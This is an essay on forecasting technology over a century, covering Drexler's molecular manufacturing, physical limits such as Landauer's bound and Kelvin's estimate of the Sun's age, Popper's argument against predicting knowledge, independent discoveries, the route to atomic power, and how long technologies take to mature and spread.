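Drexler applied exploratory engineering mainly to molecular manufacturing, in which machinery builds objects by putting reactive molecules in place one after another. He popularized the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the engineering in detail in *Nanosystems*. Open Philanthropy's list of the capabilities he argued were possible includes computers that perform 10^16 instructions per second on one watt, and production systems that could double the stock of equipment in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours).

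The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the football-shaped carbon molecule, became the best-known critic. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote two of his remarks together. In October 2000 he said that scientists who call something impossible are probably wrong, which is close to Clarke's first law. Eleven months later he wrote that self-replicating mechanical nanobots are "simply not possible in our world".

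Smalley gave two reasons, which Rintamaki (2024) recounts in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*. The first, "fat fingers", was that controlling a reaction takes about ten atoms and there isn't room for them all at the site. The second, "sticky fingers", was that an atom would cling to the tool that carried it. Drexler replied that the reactions he proposed need only about three atoms in that space, and cited experiments in which researchers had already placed single atoms. Rintamaki thinks Drexler won, and the reply to the second objection does look decisive, because one successful placement is enough to show that a tool can release an atom.

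The physicist Richard Jones makes a better criticism in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, on Soft Machines. He accepts that machines can work at the scale of single molecules, since living cells are full of them, and he finds no obvious violation of physical law in *Nanosystems*. But he objects that many vital components remain "black boxes". Drexler mostly shrinks ordinary mechanical engineering, and Jones thinks Drexler's defenders underestimate what strong surface forces and constant thermal jostling would do to gears and bearings at that size, especially at room temperature. The defenders also disagreed among themselves about the first steps to take.

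The case for molecular manufacturing depends far more on calculation than the case for the Moon rocket did. By 1910 engineers had built tanks, pumps and nozzles, and a spacecraft needed larger and better ones. Nobody has built anything like Drexler's assembler, a robot arm of about four million atoms. The design margins cover errors in the numbers, but not a mechanism that the designer left out.

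In 2026 a team at the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on a silicon surface. *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, on Somewhereville, the site of one of the team's scientists, describes the company's results as the first cases of both removing and adding atoms by this kind of mechanically guided chemistry. Rintamaki traces the first step in this work to 1990, when the physicist Don Eigler spelled out the IBM logo with 35 xenon atoms. In 2003 a Japanese group picked up silicon atoms with the tip of a microscope and put them back, which Rintamaki thinks showed that Drexler's version of the chemistry was possible. Future Timeline (2026) reports that the carbon experiment took place at 4 kelvin (−269°C) and calls practical applications a distant goal.

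Rintamaki sets out five milestones: a guided reaction of any kind, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler, and an object large enough to hold. Forty years after *Engines of Creation*, researchers have clearly reached the first. According to MIT Technology Review, Drexler expected the whole programme to take a few decades. The physics has held up so far, though most of the test is still to come. His timeline has not held up, but the method could never have supplied a date.

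### If everything possible eventually gets built

Clarke believed that people will achieve anything theoretically possible if they want it enough. Bostrom's more careful version, the technological completion conjecture, is that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases.

Clarke's version requires someone to want the particular thing very much, while Bostrom's requires only that research in general continues. In Bostrom's version, if a government underfunds one line of research, the capability still arrives, but later, either by an indirect route or because better instruments and theory have made the neglected route so easy that it takes very little effort. So choices affect the order of inventions but not the final list of capabilities.

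Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to develop, however long people tried. Or a capability might depend on one particular technology that people could develop but never do, even though other research continues. Someone could also accept the conjecture but doubt that its condition will hold, since a civilisation can collapse or stop doing research.

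If the conjecture and its condition both hold, civilisation heads towards technological maturity, the state of having nearly every capability that physics allows. Forecasters can then describe part of that distant state without predicting how civilisation will reach it, because it would probably include any device that exploratory engineers show to be possible. Bostrom considers exploratory engineering arguably the best method for judging whether an imagined technology could work.

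The conjecture sets no date, so it is of limited use for a forecast of 100 or 200 years.

### Landauer's limit

Physics can supply ceilings as well as floors. The cleanest one for computers comes from the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer, who worked out in 1961 the least heat a computer must give off when it erases one bit. A bit that could be 0 or 1 has two possible states, and erasing it leaves one. Its entropy falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^(−23) joules per kelvin. The second law does not let total entropy fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, and at temperature T that takes an amount of heat equal to

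minimum heat per erased bit = kT ln 2

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is 1.38 × 10^(−23) × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10^(−21) joules.

Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, draws about 1,000 watts and can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That is 4 × 10^(−13) joules per operation, about 140 million times the limit for erasing one bit. This comparison overstates the gap, because multiplying two numbers and adding a third involves erasing many bits. If the number is around a thousand, which is a rough guess, the chip uses about 140,000 times the limit.

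If the energy per operation halved every two and a half years, chips would close the smaller gap in about 43 years and the larger in about 68. Over a century the energy would halve 40 times and end up thousands of times below even the one-bit limit. Physics therefore rules out extending the trend in chip efficiency to 2126 for any computer that erases its bits, and we can know this without knowing anything about the chips of 2126.

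Cooling the computer doesn't help much on Earth. The limit falls in proportion to temperature, but a refrigerator needs energy to pump the heat out into a warm room, and even a perfect refrigerator uses as much energy as the cooling saves.

Landauer's limit is firm, but it applies only to computers that erase bits. A reversible computer can get below it, because each step keeps enough information to run backwards and the argument about two states becoming one doesn't apply. Drexler's list includes logic gates that lose less than 10^(−21) joules per switch, about a third of Landauer's figure. In *The Physical Limits of Computing*, the computer scientist Michael Frank recommends reversible designs as one way forward, and he thinks the basic principles of modern physics will guide such projections for many decades.

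### Loose limits, and no dates

A gap of between 140,000 and 140 million shows how loose a bound can be. Other obstacles usually stop engineers long before a fundamental one does. In its roadmap, the chip industry once predicted that 45-nanometre processors would run at 10 gigahertz, but they reached 3 to 4. R&D World reports that Igor Markov, who reviewed the limits to computing for *Nature*, also looked for "loose" limits, where engineers still have room to improve.

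Knowing that a machine is possible does not show when it will be built. Clarke credits Charles Babbage with working out the principles of automatic computing by 1819, but engineers did not build fast computers until the 1940s, more than 120 years later. Babbage's gears needed more precision than the workshops of his day could reach, and a biographer later predicted that the machine would remain a theoretical possibility for ever. Rockets took 54 years to get from Tsiolkovsky's paper to the first satellite. Someone who knew only that both machines were possible could not have told which would take longer.

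The economist Robin Hanson makes the same complaint about Drexler in *My Critique Of Drexler*, on Overcoming Bias. Hanson admires *Nanosystems* and accepts that physics allows what it describes, but notes that its conclusions fit equally well with a few more centuries of steady progress or with progress ten times slower that lasts for millennia. Hanson guessed that 27 years of work had covered 10 to 30 percent of the distance and that one to three centuries remained. At a constant pace, those percentages imply 63 to 243 more years, a range that comes entirely from the guess about the distance covered.

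Choices also affect when a technology arrives. At the end of the Second World War, American and Soviet planners could both calculate that a rocket carrying a five-ton atomic bomb between continents would have to weigh about 200 tons, compared with 14 tons for the German V-2. According to Clarke, the Americans virtually gave up long-range rockets for almost five years. The Soviets built the 200-ton rocket, found that lighter bombs had made it unnecessary for war, and used it to get into space first. Clarke also thought that without the pressure of war, harnessing nuclear fission might have taken most of a century.

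Muehlhauser's impression from reading many old predictions, given in *Futurism's Track Record*, fits all this fairly well. He thought futurists who respected known physics were far better than educated opinion at judging what would be feasible. But they were often too optimistic about when, and as poor as everyone else at foreseeing social effects or which working devices would sell. This is one reader's impression, with no count to support it, so it is only weak evidence for the physics view.

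### Kelvin's Sun, and a bound drawn in 1826

The most serious objection is that physics itself changes. In 1859 Charles Darwin estimated that the Weald, a region of southern England, was 300 million years old, which left plenty of time for natural selection. James's *Thermodynamics and Sources of Solar Heat, 1846-1862* describes how the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, replied in 1862 that the Sun could not have been shining for so long.

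Kelvin treated the Sun as a hot body that had gained its heat when gravity pulled its matter together and had been losing it ever since. Gathering the Sun's mass into its present size would release about 3.8 × 10^41 joules by modern figures, and the Sun radiates 3.8 × 10^26 joules a second, so the heat would last about 30 million years. Kelvin's estimate was similar, though he allowed for a denser centre and went up to 100 million. At the end of the essay, reprinted in his *Popular Lectures and Addresses*, he judged it most probable that the Sun had not lit the Earth for 100 million years and almost certain that it had not done so for 500 million.

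The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, so even the figure Kelvin held almost certain was too low by a factor of nine. The Sun runs on nuclear fusion, which turns about 0.7 percent of the mass of the hydrogen it consumes into energy. If a tenth of the Sun's mass fuses, the supply lasts about 10 billion years. *Kelvin, Wenner and the Ages of the Sun and the Earth*, from the American Institute of Physics, notes that the discovery of radioactivity had already called the nineteenth century's best calculations of the Earth's age into question.

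Kelvin did allow for this at the end of his essay, where he wrote that people could not go on enjoying the Sun's light for many million years longer "unless sources now unknown to us" turned up. That is more than Comte conceded, but Kelvin applied the condition only to the Sun's future, not to his limits on its past.

New physics is much more likely to overturn a claim that something is impossible than a claim that something is possible. Kelvin's limit on the Sun's age assumed that the Sun had no unknown source of energy, and one discovery overturned it. Tsiolkovsky's conclusion that rockets can leave the Earth depended only on mechanics that people had tested for two centuries, and it still held after relativity and quantum theory. Landauer's limit is a claim about what is impossible, so new physics could overturn it as it did Kelvin's, although the second law of thermodynamics, on which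 it rests, has survived every revolution in physics since Kelvin helped to formulate it.

A careful engineer in 1826 could have worked out that at least motor transport, flight and mechanical computing were possible, though not when they would arrive. Newton's mechanics is enough to derive the rocket equation, and the British mathematician William Moore had published a version by 1813. Clarke thinks that Galileo or Benjamin Franklin, shown a car, a steam turbine or a helicopter, would have understood how it worked. Babbage was already planning to calculate with gears.

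A ceiling on technology based on the physics of 1826 would have been far too low. The richest known sources of energy were then chemical, and uranium holds more than a million times as much energy for its weight. Clarke imagines telling a scientist of 1890 that bringing two pieces of a certain metal together would release the energy of ten thousand tons of coal. The scientist could have explained why this was impossible according to the physics of the time. A limit on calculating speed based on gears would have been just as wrong, because electronic computers run thousands or millions of times faster than any machine of cogs and shafts. Nobody in 1826 knew of radio waves or the electron, so an engineer could not have listed broadcasting or the transistor as either possible or impossible.

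## The view that new knowledge cannot be foreseen

The engineer of 1826 could not have foreseen the transistor because nobody had yet discovered the electron. The philosopher Karl Popper thought that every forecaster is in the same position for logical reasons, however good the data. He argued this in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, a book against theories, such as Karl Marx's, that claim to have found the laws of history and to predict its next stage. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, breaks the argument into five steps, of which three bear on technology:

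1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper concluded that there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from the population trends and farming of his day but could not know what people would later learn about growing food.

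### Describing a discovery before anyone makes it

The argument depends mostly on the claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. Popper's short defence of this claim, which Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes, is that if knowledge grows at all, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." Anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery in full would already have made it.

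Popper admitted that this was not a proof and published a longer argument in *The Open Universe* (1982). It concerns a "predictor", either a scientist or a computer, that tries to work out its own future results. The predictor cannot have the answer until it has finished the work that produces it, so the prediction always comes too late. An outsider could predict the results, but Popper applied the same reasoning to a whole society of predictors, which includes the outsider. The Taints of Liberty (2013) adds a difficulty for anyone predicting which theories other people will accept. The forecaster must keep the forecast secret, since publishing it could change those people's minds, and whether the forecaster will do so depends on what the forecaster learns later.

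The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave the argument its best-known form in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that the wheel will be invented within ten years, and a companion asks what a wheel is. The first speaker answers by describing a rim, spokes and a hub. That description is itself the invention of the wheel, so nobody can invent it later.

MacIntyre's conclusion, quoted in the University of Turku's *Future of Science*, covers only inventions that consist mainly of a radically new concept. Many discoveries don't need such a concept. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev used the gaps in his periodic table to predict an element with an atomic weight of about 68, and in 1875 a French chemist found gallium, whose atomic weight is 69.7. Mendeleev could describe gallium before it was discovered because he already knew what elements and atomic weights were.

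The same page gives a second argument, about justification. If a theory implies a discovery we don't yet believe in, the argument goes, then we don't have good enough reason to believe the theory either, and by the time we do, we have already made the discovery. This is too strong, because chemists had some reason to trust Mendeleev's table before 1875, since it already put some sixty known elements in order.

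Popper and MacIntyre rule out forecasting a new idea, but not forecasting that an existing idea will be made to work. MacIntyre's speaker has the idea of a wheel but still has to build one that carries a load. In the 54 years between Tsiolkovsky's paper and the first satellite, people could forecast spaceflight without contradicting themselves because the idea already existed.

Some discoveries are harder to foresee than the wheel. In *The problem of future knowledge* (Rescher, 2012), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher argues that earlier thinkers could not even have understood many later discoveries. The ancients knew swords well, but they did not know that a sword contains carbon or conducts electricity, because they had neither concept. If someone had told them the half-life of californium, they could not have made sense of it. A forecaster that far back would fail to foresee the questions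 later scientists ask, as well as their answers.

### How much of history depends on discovery

Popper acknowledged that his conclusion was broader than his premises. He claimed to refute predictions of history only to the extent that growing knowledge may influence it, and he accepted conditional predictions, such as an economist's forecast of the effects of a tax cut.

The philosopher Herbert Marcuse, reviewing the book in Partisan Review (1959), thought even this went too far. He argued that new knowledge changes history only once a society accepts it, and that a society accepts what fits its needs and abilities, which a forecaster can observe and project. This is a good reply for short horizons, because most of what will come to market in the next ten years has already been invented. It is weaker over a century, because most of the knowledge that society will accept or reject does not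 exist yet.

### Solutions to a stated problem

Rescher accepts that we can predict that a certain discovery will be made, and doubts only that we can know its content in advance. He ties this to a general trade-off in which more detailed claims are less secure. We may estimate that a tree is about 25 feet high, be quite sure that it is between 20 and 30 feet, and be completely certain that it is between an inch and a hundred yards. In the same way, we can be confident that future science will predict and control nature better than ours does, but not about how it will do so.

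Stating a problem does not guarantee a solution, however, as the many failed spark catchers for wood-burning locomotives showed. It is safer to predict that a question will be answered than that the answer will be yes. University of Turku gives the example of fusion power. Nobody can foresee whether the large experiments will lead to a commercial power source, but physicists have good reason to expect to find out from them.

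Predicting an average rate of improvement does not require knowing the content of any discovery, so one can forecast without contradiction that solar panels will keep getting cheaper. Popper objected to such forecasts for a different reason. He argued that a trend depends on conditions, and that even one that has lasted for centuries can change within a decade if those conditions change.

The physicist David Deutsch goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He distinguishes prediction, which draws conclusions from good explanations, from prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. In a sentence quoted by Zender, he writes that no good explanation can predict an outcome, or even its probability, when the course of events will be "significantly affected by the creation of new knowledge." On this view, a numerical forecast of the price of solar power in 2113 is prophecy,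 even if it includes error bars.

The hindcasts are evidence against the strongest form of this view. New knowledge greatly affected the cost of memory chips and solar modules, yet Farmer and Lafond's formula, after they adjusted it, gave roughly the right spread of forecast errors up to 20 years ahead. Deutsch could answer that the formula extends a pattern without explaining it, so forecasters can't know from it when the pattern will break. That is a fair worry about forecasts 100 years ahead, which nobody has tested in a comparable way.

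### Inventions made more than once

A steady rate of progress would be surprising if each invention depended on one person's lucky thought, but less so if several people were about to have the same thought. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. Their cases run from 1420 to 1901, according to Kelly (2010), and include five claimants to the steamboat and six to the electric railway. They suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. According to (Roughly) Daily (2025), Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office.

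This evidence fits Popper's argument better than it may seem to. Anyone who knew of railways and electric motors could think of joining them, but someone living before the electric motor could not. Ogburn and Thomas themselves held that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions exist, but cannot be known in advance.

The sociologist Robert Merton, in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), called discoveries "virtually inevitable" once the knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem. As Brooke recounts, he even treated discoveries with one discoverer as races that the others abandoned when they heard the result. On this view, if Darwin had not made his discovery, someone else would have. The view is very hard to test, because Merton could count a discovery in his favour whether it had one discoverer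 or two.

Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* raises a more basic objection. Ogburn and Thomas's list of examples shows that independent discovery can happen but not how often it does, because they did not count the inventions that only one person made. Counting is harder for inventions than for science. INSEAD Knowledge notes that science can share credit among several teams, while inventions come out of a very different institutional setup.

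The frequency matters, and a simple model shows how much. Suppose that each idea within reach in some period has λ independent discoverers on average, and that chance decides which ideas they hit on. The number of discoverers then follows a Poisson distribution: a fraction e^(−λ) of the ideas have none and a fraction λe^(−λ) have exactly one. Among the ideas that somebody finds, the share found more than once is

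share of multiples = 1 − λ / (e^λ − 1)

If half of all discoveries were multiples, λ would be about 1.26 and people would miss 28 percent of the ideas within reach. If one in ten were multiples, λ would be about 0.21 and they would miss 81 percent. The next generation of technology would be largely settled in advance in the first case and would depend mostly on chance in the second. The 148 cases are consistent with either. Real ideas also differ in difficulty, so people may be nearly certain to find the easy ones and miss the hard ones.

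The phrase "at about the same time" is also loose. The Marquis de Jouffroy ran a steamboat in France in 1783, and Robert Fulton began his commercial service on the Hudson in 1807. Twenty-four years is a wide gap for a claim of simultaneity, though an error of that size would be small in a forecast made a century ahead.

### Atomic power between 1933 and 1942

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, reviewed 25 years of work on splitting atoms at a meeting in Leicester. He and Frederick Soddy had calculated in 1903 that a radioactive change releases at least 20,000 times as much energy as a chemical one. At the same session John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton described firing protons at lithium with energies of up to 700,000 electronvolts. Each lithium nucleus they split released about 17 million electronvolts, more than twenty times the energy of the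 proton that split it. But almost every proton missed, so the apparatus used far more energy than the reactions released.

According to *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report in *Nature*, Rutherford warned people looking for a source of power in this work that their expectations were "the merest moonshine." The Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) told readers in New Zealand that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine. Accounts differ on whether Rutherford meant only the methods then available or doubted that anyone would ever succeed. He was right about protons. If he meant the warning as a general claim, he made the same mistake as Campbell did about the Moon rocket, by assuming that the limits of one method applied to every method.

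The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the talk in a London newspaper. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog, quoting the historian Richard Rhodes, dates his idea to 12 September, the day after the talk. While crossing a street, Szilard realised that nobody would need to fire protons if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them, and each reaction would supply the neutrons for the next two. After 80 doublings, one neutron would become about 10^24, enough to split roughly half a kilogram of uranium.

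Szilard did not know that uranium could sustain a chain reaction. He first suspected beryllium, because its published mass suggested that it could break apart, but that comparison relied on a published mass for helium that physicists later found was wrong. In 1934 he applied for a patent that described the critical mass a chain reaction needs, and he assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He wanted to pay someone to test all 92 elements but found little interest. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons split uranium. The first chain reaction ran on 2 December 1942, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*.

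Each step made it possible to state a more detailed forecast.

| Date | What physicists learned | The forecast they could now state |
|---|---|---|
| 1903 | Radioactive change releases enormous energy | People may learn to release it at will |
| February 1932 | The neutron exists | Neutrons may be the way to reach the nucleus |
| 12 September 1933 | (Szilard's idea) | A chain reaction will run if some element gives off enough neutrons |
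| December 1938 | Neutrons split uranium | Uranium is the element to try |

Rutherford made his remark one day before the idea in the third row, and he knew as much about the nucleus as anyone alive. This strongly supports Popper, since even someone so well informed could not take account of an idea that was a day away. It also shows that the argument applies to pessimists as much as to optimists, because calling atomic power moonshine for all time is a prediction about what people will never learn. Rescher draws the same conclusion in a passage on Today in Science History's *Nicholas Rescher*, arguing that since nobody can predict in detail what future science will accomplish, nobody can predict in detail what it will not.

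H. G. Wells had done better than Rutherford, though. In his novel *The World Set Free* (1914), which Szilard had read, scientists learn to release atomic energy in 1933 and nations later fight a war with atomic bombs. Wells had only the first row of the table to work from, and he got the capability right and the mechanism wrong, since his bombs keep exploding for days. He was lucky with the date, but the rest is about what one would expect, given Rescher's trade-off, from a good guess with little detail.

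After the discovery of fission, physicists could even estimate the probability of a chain reaction. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, recounts how Isidor Rabi asked Enrico Fermi whether one was a serious prospect. Fermi replied "Nuts!", meaning that it was a remote possibility, and when pressed he put it at 10 percent. Either his estimate was too low or an unlikely event occurred, but both men could describe the event in question. In 1900 nobody could have made such an estimate, because the question could not yet be asked.

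### Which forecasts survive

Forecasts of cost survive the argument, because they name no discovery, though they still depend on the trend's conditions lasting.

Physical bounds remain partly reliable even if new knowledge cannot be foreseen. A design that relies on tested physics, such as the multistage rocket, needs no new idea to be possible. But new ideas can overturn an upper limit, as they did with Kelvin's limit on the Sun's age.

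Rescher's argument also applies to technological maturity. A perfected technology would let people do everything that is possible for them, but they could know what is possible only with a completed science. So even if Bostrom is right that civilisation will eventually gain nearly every important capability, nobody could list them all now. A civilisation that believed it had finished could not be sure either, since it would be checking its technology against its own science. Deutsch's view is close to Bostrom's. As Sivers summarises him in *The Beginning of Infinity*, if the laws of physics permit a thing, only not knowing how can prevent it. But Deutsch describes this in his chapter *The Principle of Optimism* as "a way of explaining failure, not prophesying success", so it gives no assurance that people will find out how.

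Nobody can forecast a particular device that depends on ideas nobody has had yet. Nobody in 1900 could have estimated the odds of a graphite-moderated nuclear reactor, because the concepts needed to describe one did not exist. Anyone writing about 2126 is also missing ideas, and cannot know how many. Rescher contrasts this with oil. Geologists can estimate how much oil remains to be found because they know how big the Earth is, but nobody knows how much knowledge there is to find.

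The gap may also grow faster than the horizon. Ćirković and Walker (2021) argue in *Induction Ain't What It Used to Be* that intelligent beings will bring more and more of the universe under their control, and that things under intentional control are usually harder to predict than other things. Astronomers can predict where Mars will be in 2126 but not what, if anything, people will have built there. There are exceptions, since people often use control to make things more regular, as when they dam a river to stop it flooding. But a forecaster in 1826 who knew the river perfectly could not have foreseen that the dam would generate electricity, because Michael Faraday did not discover how to produce electricity from motion until 1831.

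## How long technologies take from first demonstration to mature use

The first public power stations opened about fifty years after Faraday discovered electromagnetic induction in 1831, so anyone who knew of the discovery at the time had decades of warning. If most technologies take that long to get from the laboratory into ordinary use, researchers have already demonstrated most of what people will be using in 2050, but if the delay has shrunk to a few years, much of it has yet to be demonstrated.

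### Seven histories

The dates of first demonstration and first commercial use in this table are fairly certain. The dates of mature use are judgements, and another historian could place most of them a decade earlier or later.

| Technology | First demonstration | First paying use | Mature use | Years from demonstration to maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | 1698 | 1712 | about 1900 | about 200 |
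| Electric motors in factories | 1837 | about 1884 | about 1929 | about 90 |
| Aeroplane | 1903 | 1914 | about 1960 | about 57 |
| Penicillin | 1928 | about 1943 | about 1950 | about 22 |
| Nuclear power | 1942 | 1956 | about 1990 | about 48 |
| Solar cell | 1954 | about 1956 | not yet | more than 72 |
| Computer mouse | 1964 | 1968 | about 1995 | about 31 |

Thomas Savery demonstrated a steam pump in 1698, and by 1712 Thomas Newcomen had built a better one to drain a coal mine near Dudley. Newcomen's engine burned so much coal that it was practical mainly at coal mines. James Watt's separate condenser, which he patented in 1769, cut fuel use by more than half, and in the 1780s his engines began to turn wheels as well as work pumps, so mills could use them. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reports that steam supplied about 80 percent of the power driving American factory machinery around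 1900.

Aeroplanes first carried paying passengers on a regular service in 1914, when a Florida airline began flying them one at a time across Tampa Bay. Jet airliners entered service in the 1950s, and their cruising speed has changed little since.

In 1928 Alexander Fleming noticed that a mould had killed bacteria, but he could not purify the substance responsible, and few people took it up. In 1940 a group at Oxford under Howard Florey, with the chemist Ernst Chain, made enough of it to cure infected mice. Their first patient, in 1941, improved until the supply ran out and then died. American companies were selling penicillin to the armed forces by 1943, and the public could buy it in 1945. It took 12 years to get from Fleming's discovery to the cured mice, but only five more to reach the public. The war explains much of that later speed, as it does for nuclear power. Britain's Calder Hall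 began supplying the public grid in 1956, only 14 years after Fermi's reactor.

Douglas Engelbart and Bill English built a wooden computer mouse in California in 1964, and a German firm, Telefunken, sold a similar device with its computers from 1968. The mouse was easy to make, but hardly anyone needed one until computers became cheap and had windows and icons to point at. Waiting for such computers caused nearly all of the delay in the mouse's adoption. When Engelbart's patent expired in 1987, most office computers still had no mouse.

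Bell Laboratories made a practical silicon solar cell in 1954 and used it the next year to power a telephone line in Georgia. Satellites soon carried solar cells because they had few other ways to get power for years. Solar power is now widespread and reliable, but it is still getting cheaper by about 10 percent a year, so it does not yet meet the definition of mature use after 72 years.

Start dates are uncertain too. Physicists produced electricity from light with selenium in the 1870s, and counting from then would add about 75 years to the solar cell's history. Thomas Davenport, a Vermont blacksmith, patented an electric motor in 1837 and ran machine tools with it, but his batteries cost too much and the business failed. Counting from the first power stations gives the electric motor a history of about 50 years, compared with about 90 in the table.

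### Electric power in factories

The economic historian Paul David made this slow change famous in his 1990 paper "The Dynamo and the Computer". *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please, repeats his figures. Thomas Edison's light bulb dates from 1879, yet at the turn of the century only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of factories' mechanical drive. David estimated that the motors' share reached half in about 1920, and Devine put it at 78 percent in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor.

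Those three figures lie almost exactly on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent. The rise from 5 percent in 1899 to 50 percent in 1920 requires a k of 0.14 per year, as does the rise from 50 percent to 78 percent in 1929. The growth duration is then 4.39/0.14, or 31 years, the same as Grübler found for the American canals. The dates are rounded, so the fit is less impressive than it looks, but it gives a fair idea of the pace. On this curve, motors would have passed 10 percent of factory drive around 1904, twenty years after the first one went into a factory, and 90 percent around 1936.

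Factory buildings caused much of the delay. According to History News Network's summary of David's argument, a steam-powered factory ran from one huge engine, with drive belts all moving at the same speed, so owners stacked the work on several floors around it. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor but keeping the belts changed very little. Wengenroth (1993) notes in *How They Won the Market* that electricity could hardly compete on energy cost where steam was already established. It had to offer something steam could not easily provide.

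Electricity eventually raised factory productivity by giving each machine its own motor. Workers could then stop one machine without stopping the rest, and engineers could lay out a factory on one floor in the order of the work. But that usually meant a new building, and owners with a sound old one had good reason to wait. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for three decades and then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. They attribute the jump to the new kind of factory. Over a decade, growth of 5 percent a year raises productivity by about 63 percent, compared with about 10 percent for growth of 1 percent a year.

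David wanted to reassure economists who could not find the effect of computers in the productivity figures of 1990. He argued that 1900 was about as long after the light bulb as 1990 was after the microprocessor, and that an observer in 1900 would have seen equally little effect on productivity. His example shows that a technology can start slowly and still have a large effect later, but it doesn't help predict which slow starters will. A forecaster in 1900 could have made the same argument for many devices that never became important.

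### From the laboratory to a fifth of the market

Seven famous technologies are a poor guide to the typical delay, since people remember them because they succeeded. Researchers have therefore tried to date larger sets of technologies, using the same rule for each.

Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, studied 13 technologies, from the car and the cash machine to wind turbines. They measured the time from the first laboratory test of a prototype to the point when the number in use first reached 20 percent of its peak. For a technology still growing, they used the latest number as the peak. The times ranged from 20 years for the flat-screen LCD television to 69 for the car, with a median of 32.

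The four ways of generating electricity took a median of 43 years, against 27 for the nine consumer and energy-using products. Gross and colleagues suggest this is because power stations last for decades, so owners replace them slowly, and because engineers need time to scale them up. By their dating, nuclear power took from 1941 to 1980 in France, and solar power from 1954 to 2009 in Germany. Each took at least 18 of those years to reach a commercial market.

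By their rule the car took 69 years, which surprised them. Americans owned 258 million household vehicles in 2014, and they reached 20 percent of that number, about 52 million, in 1954. Yet by 1929 there was already about one car for every five Americans. Much of the 69 years therefore reflects a century of growth in population and income, which kept raising the number of cars in use and with it the 20 percent mark. The 24 years given for the LED lamp is too short, because the lamp, as they say themselves, had not yet reached widespread use. In 2016 it still made up only 0.6 percent of the bulbs in British homes.

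Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, timed the early phase of 16 energy technologies, from the first product sold in a continuing series to the year when 2.5 percent of potential users had adopted the technology. This phase averaged 22 years. It lasted 85 years for steam engines, 13 for nuclear power and 7 for jet aircraft. These figures depend heavily on the start and end points chosen. With the earliest defensible start and the latest defensible end, the average rises to 75 years. For the stationary steam engine, the possible end dates run from 1727 to 1880.

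They also cite a study of 30 American product innovations that took an average of 30 years to get from invention to the market and another 14 before sales took off. The 44-year total is longer than Gross and colleagues' median, even though sales take off before a product reaches a fifth of its peak. Results from different samples can easily differ by a decade or more.

### How fast things spread once they start

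There is far more data on the later part of the curve. In *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries*, Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026) fitted a logistic curve to each of 5,990 national records of adoption, such as the number of telephones in Spain each year. They kept the 1,750 records, covering 112 technologies, that the curve fitted closely. Among these, the median k is 0.16, which corresponds to a growth duration of 27.5 years.

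Newer technologies spread faster. The median growth duration falls from 44 years for a technology first sold in 1743, where the data begin, to 7.2 years for one first sold in 2011, where they end. Both figures rest on little evidence, because three quarters of the dated records are for technologies first sold by 1936. The average trend is a better summary. Each decade of later arrival adds about 0.02 to the growth rate k. For a technology at the median, arriving a decade later shortens the growth duration from 27.5 years to 24.4, and arriving a century later would shorten it to about 12.

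Small, cheap, simple and short-lived technologies also spread faster than large and complicated ones. But no combination of these traits, with or without the characteristics of the country, explains more than 32 percent of the differences in speed, so they are a weak basis for forecasting how fast a new technology will spread.

Studies disagree on whether products that replace an existing one spread faster than wholly new ones. Gross and colleagues found that replacements became widespread sooner, in 27 years rather than 35.5, and Bento and Wilson found something similar for the early phase. Greene and colleagues expected the same result but found the reverse. Both findings may be right, because a replacement can get started early by using existing roads, sockets and shops, but people may then switch only as their old equipment wears out. However, the groups compared are small or loosely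 defined, and nobody has tested this explanation directly.

Combining the studies gives roughly 54 years from first demonstration to something like mature use. Gross and colleagues found that it took 32 years to get from the laboratory to the 20 percent mark. On a logistic curve, going from 20 to 90 percent of the ceiling takes ln(36)/k years, or 82 percent of the growth duration, which adds about 22 years if the growth duration is 27.5 years. The two samples differ, so the total could easily be wrong by ten years or more, but it is within the range of the seven histories, between nuclear power and the aeroplane.

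### Arrival in other countries

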